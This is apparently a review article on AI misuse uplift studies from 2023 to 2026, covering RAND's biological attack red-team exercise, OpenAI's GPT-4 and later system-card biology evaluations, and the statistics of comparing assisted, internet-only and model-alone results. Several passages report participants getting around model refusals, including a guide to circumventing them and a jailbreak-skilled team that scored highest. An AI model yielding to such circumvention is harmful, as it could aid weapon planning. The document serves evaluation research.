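# Model-alone and human-assisted results in AI misuse uplift studies, 2023 to 2026

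## What is measured with a model, with a person, and with both

An uplift study is an experiment that measures whether people do better at a task with an AI model than without one. In AI safety, the tasks stand in for parts of a harmful project, such as planning a biological attack, breaking into a computer network or writing a fraudulent email. The model is usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The first such studies with human participants date from 2023. They matter because AI companies have tied their release decisions to similar questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It finds that they are largely concerned with whether a model materially helps someone without expertise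 to produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The same companies also test their models without a human user. An evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions, and a program or a panel of specialists scores the answers. Developers can rerun such a test for every new version, which would be hard to do with a trial that needs dozens of people for weeks. The score is often a poor forecast of what a person could do with the model, and it can be too high or too low.

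The two measurements are easy to confuse because "uplift" is used in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing meanings. RAND, an American policy research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to the question of how bad actors might use AI for real-world harm. When OpenAI has used the word, it has meant the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human performance. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that the notion "is not well defined". In a trial with human participants, uplift is most usefully defined narrowly, as the improvement in people's performance from having a model, measured against people without one.

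### Four groups

An uplift study can collect four kinds of score on a task. People in the internet-only arm ("arm" is the clinical-trial word for a group working under one set of conditions) have search engines, published papers and their own knowledge, but no AI model. People in the assisted arm have the internet and one or more models. In the model-alone arm, markers score the model's own answers, and no person guides the model. The expert baseline is the score of trained specialists on the same tasks without AI help.

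Participants in the internet-only and assisted arms are usually novices, people with little or no training in the field, but studies define "novice" differently. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. They reasoned that people with less training could not act on a model's advice, and that people with more might not need it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology for their written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some knowledge of Python for their coding tasks. ("In silico" tasks are biology tasks done entirely on a computer or on paper.) Because of these differences, an uplift of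 25 points among film graduates does not mean the same thing as an uplift of 25 points among biology undergraduates.

Expert baselines vary just as much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for developers to state who the experts were, how long they had and what motivated them, because hurried or bored experts set too low a baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had up to an hour and a half, so a novice who beat the experts may have had three to six times as long.

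### Uplift and shortfall

Suppose that on a test the internet-only arm gets 20% of the questions right, the assisted arm 45% and the model alone 60%. Uplift is the assisted score minus the internet-only score, here 25 percentage points. The shortfall is the model-alone score minus the assisted score, here 15 points. Both can be large at once. In this example, the assisted participants scored more than twice as high as the internet-only participants, but they would have scored higher still by entering the evaluators' prompts and submitting the model's replies unchanged.

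Uplift and shortfall add up to 40 points, the difference between the internet-only arm's score and the model's score alone. Comparing a model's test score with the score of people using a search engine gives only this 40-point difference, which doesn't measure how people perform when they use the model.

A few more invented cases show how loosely the two quantities hang together.

| Invented case | Internet-only | Assisted | Model alone | Uplift (points) | Shortfall (points) |
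|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 45% | 60% | 25 | 15 |
| A stronger model, used much as before | 20% | 50% | 80% | 30 | 30 |
| Questions that a search engine can settle | 55% | 57% | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| People who add something to the model | 20% | 45% | 35% | 25 | −10 |

A better model can increase both uplift and shortfall if its users gain only part of the improvement. Both are nearly zero on easy questions. The same 25-point uplift can occur whether the model alone scores higher or lower than its users, so a study needs a model-alone arm to distinguish the two cases.

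Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, and two ratios are in use. The ratio of success rates in the example is 45/20, or 2.25. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate:

$$\frac{0.45/0.55}{0.20/0.80} = \frac{0.818}{0.25} \approx 3.27$$

The ratio of rates and the odds ratio are close when success is rare but diverge when it is common. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of rates of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02, while a rise from 50% to 90% gives 1.8 and 9. Statisticians use odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for right-or-wrong outcomes, produces them directly. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without, but this figure is an odds ratio. The statistically adjusted accuracies are about 5% and just over 17%, so the ratio of rates is closer to 3.5 and the uplift is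 about 12 points. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an assisted accuracy of 12% to 27% if the internet-only rate stays at 5%. Gupta and colleagues, in their table of earlier studies, list the same result simply as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy.

### Why the model's score is neither a ceiling nor a floor

The assisted arm can score below the model alone, even though a person with a model can always copy its answer. Copying only works if the person asks the question as well as the evaluators did, recognises the right answer, and trusts it over a half-remembered fact or a plausible website. When two models disagree, a novice has little basis for choosing between them. Some participants also leave out a detail that the model needed, or stop a reply too early. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their novices relied on the models too little, and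 cite a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone for this habit.

The model's score is not an upper limit on what a person can score with its help either. People can find a source that the model did not have, compare answers from different models, ask a follow-up question, or notice that a number is absurd. Most automated biology tests score one reply to one prompt, and an hour of conversation may produce better answers from the same system. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone scored higher than the assisted novices on most question sets, but the novices scored higher on a minority of them.

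In wet lab studies, participants handle physical biological material, which a chat model cannot do. Evaluators can score the model's written advice, but that is a different task from the one the participants attempt, so the model-alone and human-assisted results are not directly comparable.

### What a fair comparison needs

A shortfall is evidence about how people use models only if the arms differ in nothing else. Both should have the same items, scoring, tools and time, and the same model version with the same tendency to refuse. Hardly any study meets all these conditions, and one virology design task in the work of Zhang and colleagues shows how many ways a study can fail to meet them.

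The instructions for human participants accidentally left out a passage covering three of the ten marking criteria in one part of the task. The researchers marked the people on the remaining seven criteria and the models on all ten. The people also received the key published paper at the start, while the models had to find the literature themselves on the web. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero, which lowered the models' average. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or try another model.

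Developers often test a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't affect the results. This imitates the situation of somebody who has found a way around the safeguards. Testing the version with safeguards as well is safer, because the helpful-only score may understate what the system can do. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety tests) in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the extra training that removes refusals may also damage the model's abilities.

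Keeping the model version constant is hard because participants in the assisted arm may choose among half a dozen models, and companies replace their products while a trial is running. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and they added it to the available models. Eleven percent of participants used it, with no significant effect on the results.

Tools and time are part of elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. On most of their question sets, Zhang and colleagues gave each model one bare prompt per question, with no worked examples, and compared its answers with those of people who had between an hour and a half and six hours, depending on the set. More effort at elicitation would probably have raised the model-alone scores, and so widened the shortfall, without any change in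 what the people did. McCaslin and colleagues show developers what good reporting looks like with a made-up results table, in which one model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra supporting software, longer limits and the best of five attempts. That hypothetical 16-point difference is larger than the entire shortfall in the example above. McCaslin and colleagues also cite real work by Davidson and others in which single techniques of this kind raised a model's scores to the level of much larger models.

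Participants in the internet-only arm also need to be kept from using AI, since a participant who secretly consults a chatbot shrinks the measured uplift. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so Zhang and colleagues had their internet-only participants use Google's "Web" tab to avoid them. They also logged every model call on the study's own platform, but concede that they could not rule out AI use elsewhere.

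### Small samples

Even a perfectly matched comparison can have too few participants to give a clear result. If the invented example were a trial with 20 people in each arm, each attempting one task, and 4 succeeded without the model and 9 with it, the uplift would be 25 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −3 to 53. Even if evaluators had run the model alone often enough to treat its 60% success rate as exact, the interval for the assisted arm's true rate would run from about 23% to 67%, which is consistent with no shortfall. With 200 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would be about 16 to 34 points for the uplift and 8 to 22 for the shortfall.

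Real trials have often been small. Romero-Severson and colleagues had five people in each arm, so one person's success changed that arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. Asking each participant more questions helps, but a hundred answers from ten people carry less information than one answer each from a hundred people, because answers from the same person resemble each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, stricter than the 0.05 that most fields accept.

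### Three kinds of study

Some studies score people and models on the same items. Zhang and colleagues did this, and also had expert scores for four of their eight question sets. Only studies of this kind make it possible to calculate a shortfall, and the mismatches described above still affect how reliable it is.

Other work measures both the model alone and people using it, but on different tasks. This usually appears in system cards, where a developer reports the model's own scores on automated question sets and, separately, a trial in which participants write a plan with or without its help. Anthropic has run such trials for several Claude models. Subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless, because the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly and a mark for a written plan have no common scale. McCaslin and colleagues write that developers' reports often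 omit basic details of method, so an outsider may be unable to tell how closely the tasks correspond.

A third group of studies measured only participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, and a study by Romero-Severson and colleagues each compared an assisted arm with an internet-only arm. The largest study is by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Their 527 participants wrote attack plans for invented scenarios in all four weapon domains. Some worked with a search engine, some with a pre-release model, and some planned first without the model and revised with it the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used a model. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale,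 both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. They reported that only the radiological domain met these criteria.

The chemical and radiological tests had no model-alone arm, but specialists judged whether the instruction in the model-assisted plans reached the level of an expert teacher. It did in 69% of cases for chemical plans and 68% for radiological ones. Despite these similar results, the chemical plans showed no material uplift over what people managed with a search engine.

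## The first red-team exercises, 2023 to January 2024

The earliest studies already measured participants without also scoring the model alone. In June 2023 Emily Soice and four colleagues described an exercise in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers took the results as a sign that language models would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise had no internet-only arm, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues noted in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), so it could not show how much the chatbots added to what the students could have found with a search engine.

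Two larger studies made that comparison. RAND announced the results of one on 25 January 2024, in a newsletter headed *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, and OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) six days later. Both studies tested models from 2023, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Neither had a model-alone arm. The experts marked only participants' plans and answers, and the notes and appendices contain no separate score for a model.

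### RAND's fifteen cells

In a red-team exercise, people play an attacker. RAND published the design of one such exercise in October 2023, along with some worrying replies from the models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the scores three months later. The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, worked in "cells" of three. Each cell had to write a plan for a biological attack that fitted the aims and resources of an invented scenario.

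Twelve of the 15 teams were red cells. The organisers suggested that each include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to language models, so the teams were not novices. The attackers in the four scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three red cells worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one also had a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random. The internet-only arm produced four plans and the assisted arm produced eight.

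The cells had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. They could not use printed material, the dark web or non-English sources. Every cell received a two-page guide to working with an AI assistant, including ways to get around its refusals. Mouton and colleagues withheld the models' names so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products. Gupta and colleagues later described the exercise as a test of GPT-4, which the RAND report does not confirm.

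Eight adjudicators, four with expertise in biology and four in security, marked the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave first scores separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the adjudicator with the lowest score explained it first and the one with the highest score second, and after the discussion all of them submitted final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the averages for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O) into a viability score, the geometric mean of the two:

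$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

The viability score is the geometric mean of the operational and biological scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when the two differ. It was used on the reasoning that an attack fails if either half of the plan fails. In the third scenario, the LLM A cell had an operational score of 4.50, one of the best in the exercise, but a biological score of 1.25, the worst of all. Its viability score was 2.37, while the ordinary average would be 2.88.

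| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight assisted plans averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the internet-only average (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about 64% of such exercises. Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and those with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). For the two models combined, assisted plans scored 0.75 points lower on biological feasibility (p = 0.37) and 0.31 points higher on operational feasibility (p = 0.41). The result most favourable to a model was LLM A's 0.88-point advantage in operational feasibility (p = 0.14). No cell, with or without a model,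 wrote a plan that the adjudicators considered satisfactory.

These averages are imprecise because there were so few plans. The 12 viability scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points for the difference, so the results are compatible with a gain of up to about 0.8 points. On the adjudicators' scale, one point separates a plan with "multiple flaws" from a plan with "several modest flaws". Mouton and colleagues estimated that the smallest difference they could have detected was about one point. They also estimated that they would need ten times as many cells for a difference of 0.22 to be significant, but applying the usual sample-size formula to their scores gives about sixteen times as many.

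### The crimson and black cells

RAND gave the third scenario to three additional cells, all with access to a model. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The one using LLM A scored 2.12 for viability and the one using LLM B scored 1.25, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only red cell. The 1.25 is doubtful, because the report also gives that cell a biological score of 3.00 and an operational score of 1.25, which would make its viability 1.94. Its plan ranks last of the 15 with either score.

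The crimson cells were the groups in the exercise most like the novices of later trials, but their results can't be used to measure uplift because no crimson cell worked with the internet alone. They may have done badly despite the models' help or because of misplaced trust in it.

The "black" cell joined later, after the researchers saw red cells struggling to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at getting round models' refusals but had no background in biology or military operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 cells. Only four experts scored it, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by just over half a point on average. With half a point taken off, its score would still have been well above the others for that scenario.

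LLM B seems to have contributed little to this success. Based on the chat logs and interviews, Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological score to diligent reading of the scientific literature and found that the plan's central tactics did not come from the model. They concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model, as did Matthew Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. This conclusion rests on one exceptional team and two poor ones, but differences this large between teams would make it hard to detect a moderate effect of a model by comparing eight plans with four.

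### Weak models, refusals or poor use

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the language models of summer 2023. They said they had not measured the gap between that frontier and the knowledge an attacker would need, and they left open whether the next generation of models would close it. They also wrote that their results could not rule out a risk.

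The qualifications are easier to defend than the conclusion. A team can fail to benefit from a model because the model lacks the knowledge, because it refuses to share it, or because the team doesn't ask well or doesn't recognise a good answer. The researchers acknowledged that possible reasons for the null result included participants who could not imitate real attackers and a study design that hindered a workable plan, and that either could hide a dangerous capability.

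The chat logs suggest that refusals mattered a good deal for LLM A. It declined to answer many detailed questions, and most of its users said in interviews that they had gone back to the internet. One cell found it hard to use "even as a research assistant". Unsurprisingly, these cells scored similarly to the internet-only cells, since both groups were largely relying on the internet.

LLM B answered more readily, but some users still needed four or five attempts to get a reply. The replies came in small pieces, and checking them took time. One cell thought the need to verify them might cancel out the benefit. Mouton and colleagues couldn't determine whether LLM B's scores were lower because teams had accepted false information without checking it or because checking had slowed them down. The cell in the first scenario was pleased with LLM B and said it had obtained the information it needed,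 but its plan had the lowest viability score of all 12 red cells, so user satisfaction was evidently a poor guide to whether the model had helped.

Mouton and colleagues also cited an experiment with management consultants, in which a language model raised the quality of work by more than 40% on tasks within the model's abilities but made consultants 19% less likely to reach a correct answer on a task beyond those abilities. This makes a slightly negative effect plausible, but it does not establish whether attack planning was within the abilities of the models in the RAND exercise. Including a model without safeguards might have helped to answer that question, but the exercise did not do so.

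### OpenAI's hundred participants

The 100 participants in OpenAI's study worked individually for hours rather than weeks. Half were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4.

Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Each task used a different biological agent and process so that nobody would learn every stage for any one weapon. This design does not match Walsh's criticism that the study relied on a single threat scenario, although five short tasks with set answers are narrower in scope than RAND's open-ended plans. Participants had up to five hours under supervision and took a median of a little over three.

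A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The study used a model without a participant only to grade answers, not to write them.

Participants who missed an early step also lost the marks for the more advanced steps in the same section. OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would prevent success at the later ones. Walsh objected that somebody who made one early mistake could score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. The rule suits a study of whether people could complete a task, but it makes the scores less sensitive to partial gains in knowledge, the kind a weak model would most likely produce.

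With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and average completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. Innovation scores were low in all groups, and the model neither saved time nor made the tasks seem easier. OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might reflect how much people wrote down, since language models produce long answers and people using a search engine may not record every detail they find.

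The two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4, so the larger gain among experts may not mean that specialists get more out of a model. Experts had a helpful-only version in a secure facility, while students had the ordinary version with its safeguards. A text search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert conversations, and students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around the refusals. The students' lower uplift could come from the safeguards, their weaker background or chance. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts.

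Neither version of GPT-4 had web browsing or data-analysis tools. Use of the model was optional, and some people in the assisted arm never sent it a message, while others consulted nothing else. Those who used only the model still decided what to ask it and what to submit, so their results are not model-alone results.

### The dispute over significance

OpenAI described its finding as "at most a mild uplift" and said the differences were not statistically significant. Whether they were significant depends on how many hypotheses one thinks the study was testing.

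OpenAI compared the two arms with a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation among individuals. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvement, and OpenAI ran them separately for each task, measure and cohort. Running many tests makes false positives more likely. With ten independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one is about 40%. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold would be 0.005 for the ten comparisons of accuracy (five tasks in two cohorts) and 0.001 for all fifty combinations of task, measure and cohort. No difference was statistically significant after the correction. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages, gave the same result.

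OpenAI added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed the correction, the difference would have been significant. It did not specify whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this footnote to criticize the study's statistical correction. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds, while this study had one obvious question, set in advance, about whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, a single test of overall accuracy would have answered that question, and the result would have been positive. Marcus thought that the company had underreported a risk, probably by accident. He also pointed out that failing to find a significant effect among groups of 25 does not show that there is no effect.

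Both points are sound. The second also undermines the phrase "at most", because a trial this small cannot rule out a true gain well above the one it measured. Marcus's argument about scores above a threshold is weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people in each arm scored 8 or more on each task, a level it chose as a sign of concern. It compared the arms using Barnard's exact test, which is designed for small samples, and again found no significant difference. Marcus observed that experts with GPT-4 reached that score more often on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the stronger biologists happened to be in the assisted arm, they would raise its results on every task.

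He also noted that on one task 4 of 25 experts with the model reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and described this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. However, only a score of 10 meant success on OpenAI's scale. By Fisher's exact test, which is similar to Barnard's, a difference at least this large in the model's favour would occur about 17% of the time even if the model had no effect.

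OpenAI wrote in the study that the usual statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, whereas a false negative may do more harm in a test for dangerous capabilities, and it called for methods better suited to such tests. Researchers have since disagreed about which methods to use. The 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is as strict as the Bonferroni correction for ten tests. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their laboratory pilot that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should aim to describe how a model changes what people do.

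OpenAI's results are modest evidence that a helpful-only GPT-4 made experts somewhat more accurate on written tasks. They provide very little evidence about whether the ordinary version helped students.

Walsh said that the differences in both studies could have been significant with many more participants. A significant result would have meant uplift in OpenAI's study, but in RAND's, where the average difference was negative, it would have meant that the models made plans worse. Peppin and colleagues did not make this distinction when they summarised every early study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase in risk. They read the literature as evidence that the models then available did not meaningfully add to the danger. They also observed that Gryphon Scientific was involved in most of that work. The firm supplied participants and two of the adjudicators for RAND's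 study, and the tasks, marking scheme and graders for OpenAI's, so the two null results are less independent than they look.

RAND published another view after its January 2024 report. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security.

### A person in the loop

OpenAI paid to recruit people because the first of its design principles was that fully understanding access to information requires human participants. It wrote that "language models will often provide better information with a human in the loop". A person can adapt the prompt and correct the model's mistakes, so in OpenAI's view automated tests could miss what a determined user would obtain.

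OpenAI never compared the assisted arm with the model alone, so the expectation that assisted participants would do better was untested. It was reasonable for GPT-4, which often made errors that a biologist would catch. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in 2026, and the expectation did not hold on most of their question sets.

OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire", an early signal that a model had become dangerous, so the direction of any error matters. A trial with participants gives an earlier warning than testing the model alone if people improve on what the model can do by itself. If they get less out of it than it could provide, the warning comes late, and a company may approve a model whose abilities its volunteers failed to draw out. OpenAI tried to prevent this by teaching participants how to prompt a language model and what mistakes to expect, giving them time to practise,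 and letting them ask the instructors questions. Such training may help people use a model better, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ability they left unused.

A model-alone arm could have shown whether LLM B was weak or its users had prompted it poorly. Suppose RAND's researchers had entered a fixed series of prompts into LLM B for each scenario and mixed the resulting plans in with the others for marking. Scores of 6 or 7 would have shown that the model could do far better than the 2.96 its users achieved, and that the null result reflected the users and their working methods. Scores near 2 would have suggested a weak model, though less firmly, because evaluators can also prompt a model badly. Repeated refusals would have shown only that the safeguards worked against those prompts, and the researchers would have needed a helpful-only version to measure the model's underlying capability.

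A model-alone arm would have added little work to the exercise. A cell of three could spend up to 240 hours on a plan, while a model-written plan would have taken mainly the adjudicators' time. The obstacles were even smaller at OpenAI, where the tasks were short, the marking scheme existed, and the company had a version of GPT-4 that would answer without refusing. If GPT-4 alone had outscored the experts who used it, their 0.88-point gain would have understated what the model could offer. A lower score would have been direct evidence in favor of having a person in the loop. OpenAI's next participant test, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), was accompanied by a model-alone score, but on a separate set of questions.

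## OpenAI's move to testing models alone, 2024 to 2026

For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI ran another trial with experts and novices, this time testing both groups with the same versions of the model. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI randomly assigned people from both groups to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that it had trained not to refuse dangerous questions. Gryphon Scientific again helped write the questions and marking schemes, which covered all the main stages of creating a biological threat.

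OpenAI described the trial in one paragraph and gave the pass rates only in a chart. The text does not give the number of participants, the time they had, or the definition of a novice. It is also unclear whether people with a model could search the internet. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti roughly estimated the results. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He estimated that experts with the internet scored 30–50%, while novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. He did not specify which version of GPT-4o the novices used.

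If these figures are right, the uplift for novices was between 20 and 50 percentage points, and novices with GPT-4o did at least as well as experts with a search engine. OpenAI still rated the model's biological risk "Low" and did not explain how the trial led to that rating. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a "medium" rating required a model to improve experts' ability to create a known threat. Good written answers are only part of that ability, but outsiders could not tell how much weight OpenAI had given them.

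The same card gives one biology score for GPT-4o working alone, 69% on questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that specialists seldom write down). OpenAI asked the model each question ten times and graded its most frequent answer. The participants answered different questions, so the card provides an uplift but no shortfall.

### GPT-4o's near-zero score

A month later, in the system card for a newer model, o1-preview, OpenAI published a model-alone score for GPT-4o on long written questions about biological threats. Righetti read the score as roughly 0%. Novices using GPT-4o had scored 50–70%, so the model alone would be 50 to 70 percentage points lower, a far larger shortfall than any other in the uplift literature up to then. He suggested this was a sign that having a novice "in the loop" could matter a great deal, but cautioned that OpenAI might have changed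 the questions or the scoring between the two tests.

Refusals are another possible explanation. In OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (February 2025), a helpful-only version of the research agent scored above 20% in every category of the long written questions. Versions with safeguards refused and scored 0% on all the steps needed for physical success. If OpenAI used the ordinary GPT-4o for the o1-preview card, the near-zero score may only reflect refusals. Some trial participants had a version that did not refuse, and the others could rephrase their requests.

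The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people improved on the model. Running the helpful-only version alone on the participants' questions would have shown whether they did, as it would have in the GPT-4 study.

### Old human answers, new models

OpenAI reused human answers from the GPT-4o trial to evaluate later models. The *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, describes a test in which 46 biology experts compared pairs of answers to long written questions, one from a model and one from a human expert. They judged which answer was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out in a laboratory. The models included o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three best written in the GPT-4o trial by experts who had only the internet to help them. The helpful-only o3-mini beat these answers on all three measures.

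The baseline was demanding because it used only the best three answers, and formatting them to resemble the models' answers reduced the risk that evaluators would reward style. But the test compares the model-alone arm with an internet-only arm, so it does not measure uplift. Experts also rated ease of execution by reading a procedure, and they may find instructions easy that a novice could not follow.

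OpenAI used a helpful-only o1-preview to grade other long answers, after checking its judgments against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI reported that o3-mini had either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or exceeded 20% on four of the five stages. Neither criterion is hard to meet if GPT-4o's rate was close to zero, and a model could meet both while failing most of the questions.

In one part of the o3-mini testing, seven biology experts used a helpful-only version of the model for a week while they answered the long questions. OpenAI listed the purpose as finding out how well experts perform with and without the model, but it published only their opinions. All seven found the model significantly useful beyond the internet, and four said it had sped up their searches and supplied information they would not have found online. It also sometimes gave them incorrect details. Without scores or an internet-only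 arm, these opinions do not measure uplift either.

### Righetti's objection

OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" in September 2024 because the model was significantly more useful than a search engine to trained experts planning an attack. The next level, "high", was for models that would enable someone with basic training to create a threat. OpenAI decided that o1-preview fell short of it because creating a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". Under OpenAI's framework, a "high" rating would have barred the model's release until safeguards reduced the risk to "medium".

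OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released o1-preview. In the meantime, it relied on three multiple-choice tests that the model took alone. Righetti argued that such tests would support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly failed them. He found that the model did rather well on them. The scores below are for a nearly finished version of o1-preview.

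| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 57% | 74.5% | about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (predicting the results of DNA experiments) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 60% |

Righetti's case is strongest on ProtocolQA, a test by the research organisation FutureHouse. The final version of o1-preview scored 81%, slightly more than experts who could use Google. FutureHouse had published the experts' score, but OpenAI had not mentioned it. OpenAI gave no expert baseline for the tacit-knowledge questions, so nobody outside the company could judge that result. Righetti pointed out that difficult question sets often contain errors, so the model's score of 69% might already have matched that of specialists.

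Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap. Righetti reasonably doubted that the test had much bearing on hands-on work. He also noted that experts had specialised DNA software and could divide a problem into steps, while the model had to answer in one go. However, he reported some evidence that software would not close the gap. The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, gave o1-preview and other models such tools and found "no clear effect" on this test.

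Righetti did not claim that o1-preview could help a novice make a weapon. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do a harder task, but passing the test shows little about whether it can. OpenAI's tests therefore didn't settle whether o1-preview could help a novice, though OpenAI gave an answer in its system card.

### What the later baselines showed

OpenAI's later cards filled some of the gaps Righetti had identified, though their biology sections do not mention his essay. For the o3-mini card, OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions as short-answer questions and had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus scored 54%. The ordinary o3-mini scored 23%, about the same as o1 and o1-preview. So o1-preview roughly matched experts when it could choose from a list of answers, but scored only slightly more than half the median expert's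 score when it had to find the error and the remedy itself. This is better evidence for OpenAI's original conclusion than anything Righetti could examine.

The new baseline for tacit knowledge supports Righetti's argument. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on these questions, and the consensus answer (the option most experts chose) was right 80% of the time. With 69%, o1-preview therefore scored higher than most individual experts but lower than the consensus. On a third test, BioLP-Bench, Righetti had found results outside OpenAI's system card in which o1-preview scored 36% and experts scored 38%.

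The remaining gap, on Cloning Scenarios, soon closed. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. He found that several of the models released by April 2025 matched or exceeded experts on Cloning Scenarios.

OpenAI kept its conclusion about novices in the o3-mini card, with one added word: laboratory skills were something the models could not "yet" replace.

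### The Virology Capabilities Test

By then OpenAI was also using virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Götting and colleagues published this question set in 2025 as the Virology Capabilities Test. The questions cover troubleshooting failed experiments because laboratory work depends on knowledge that people pick up in meetings and hallway conversations and rarely find in textbooks, as SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains.

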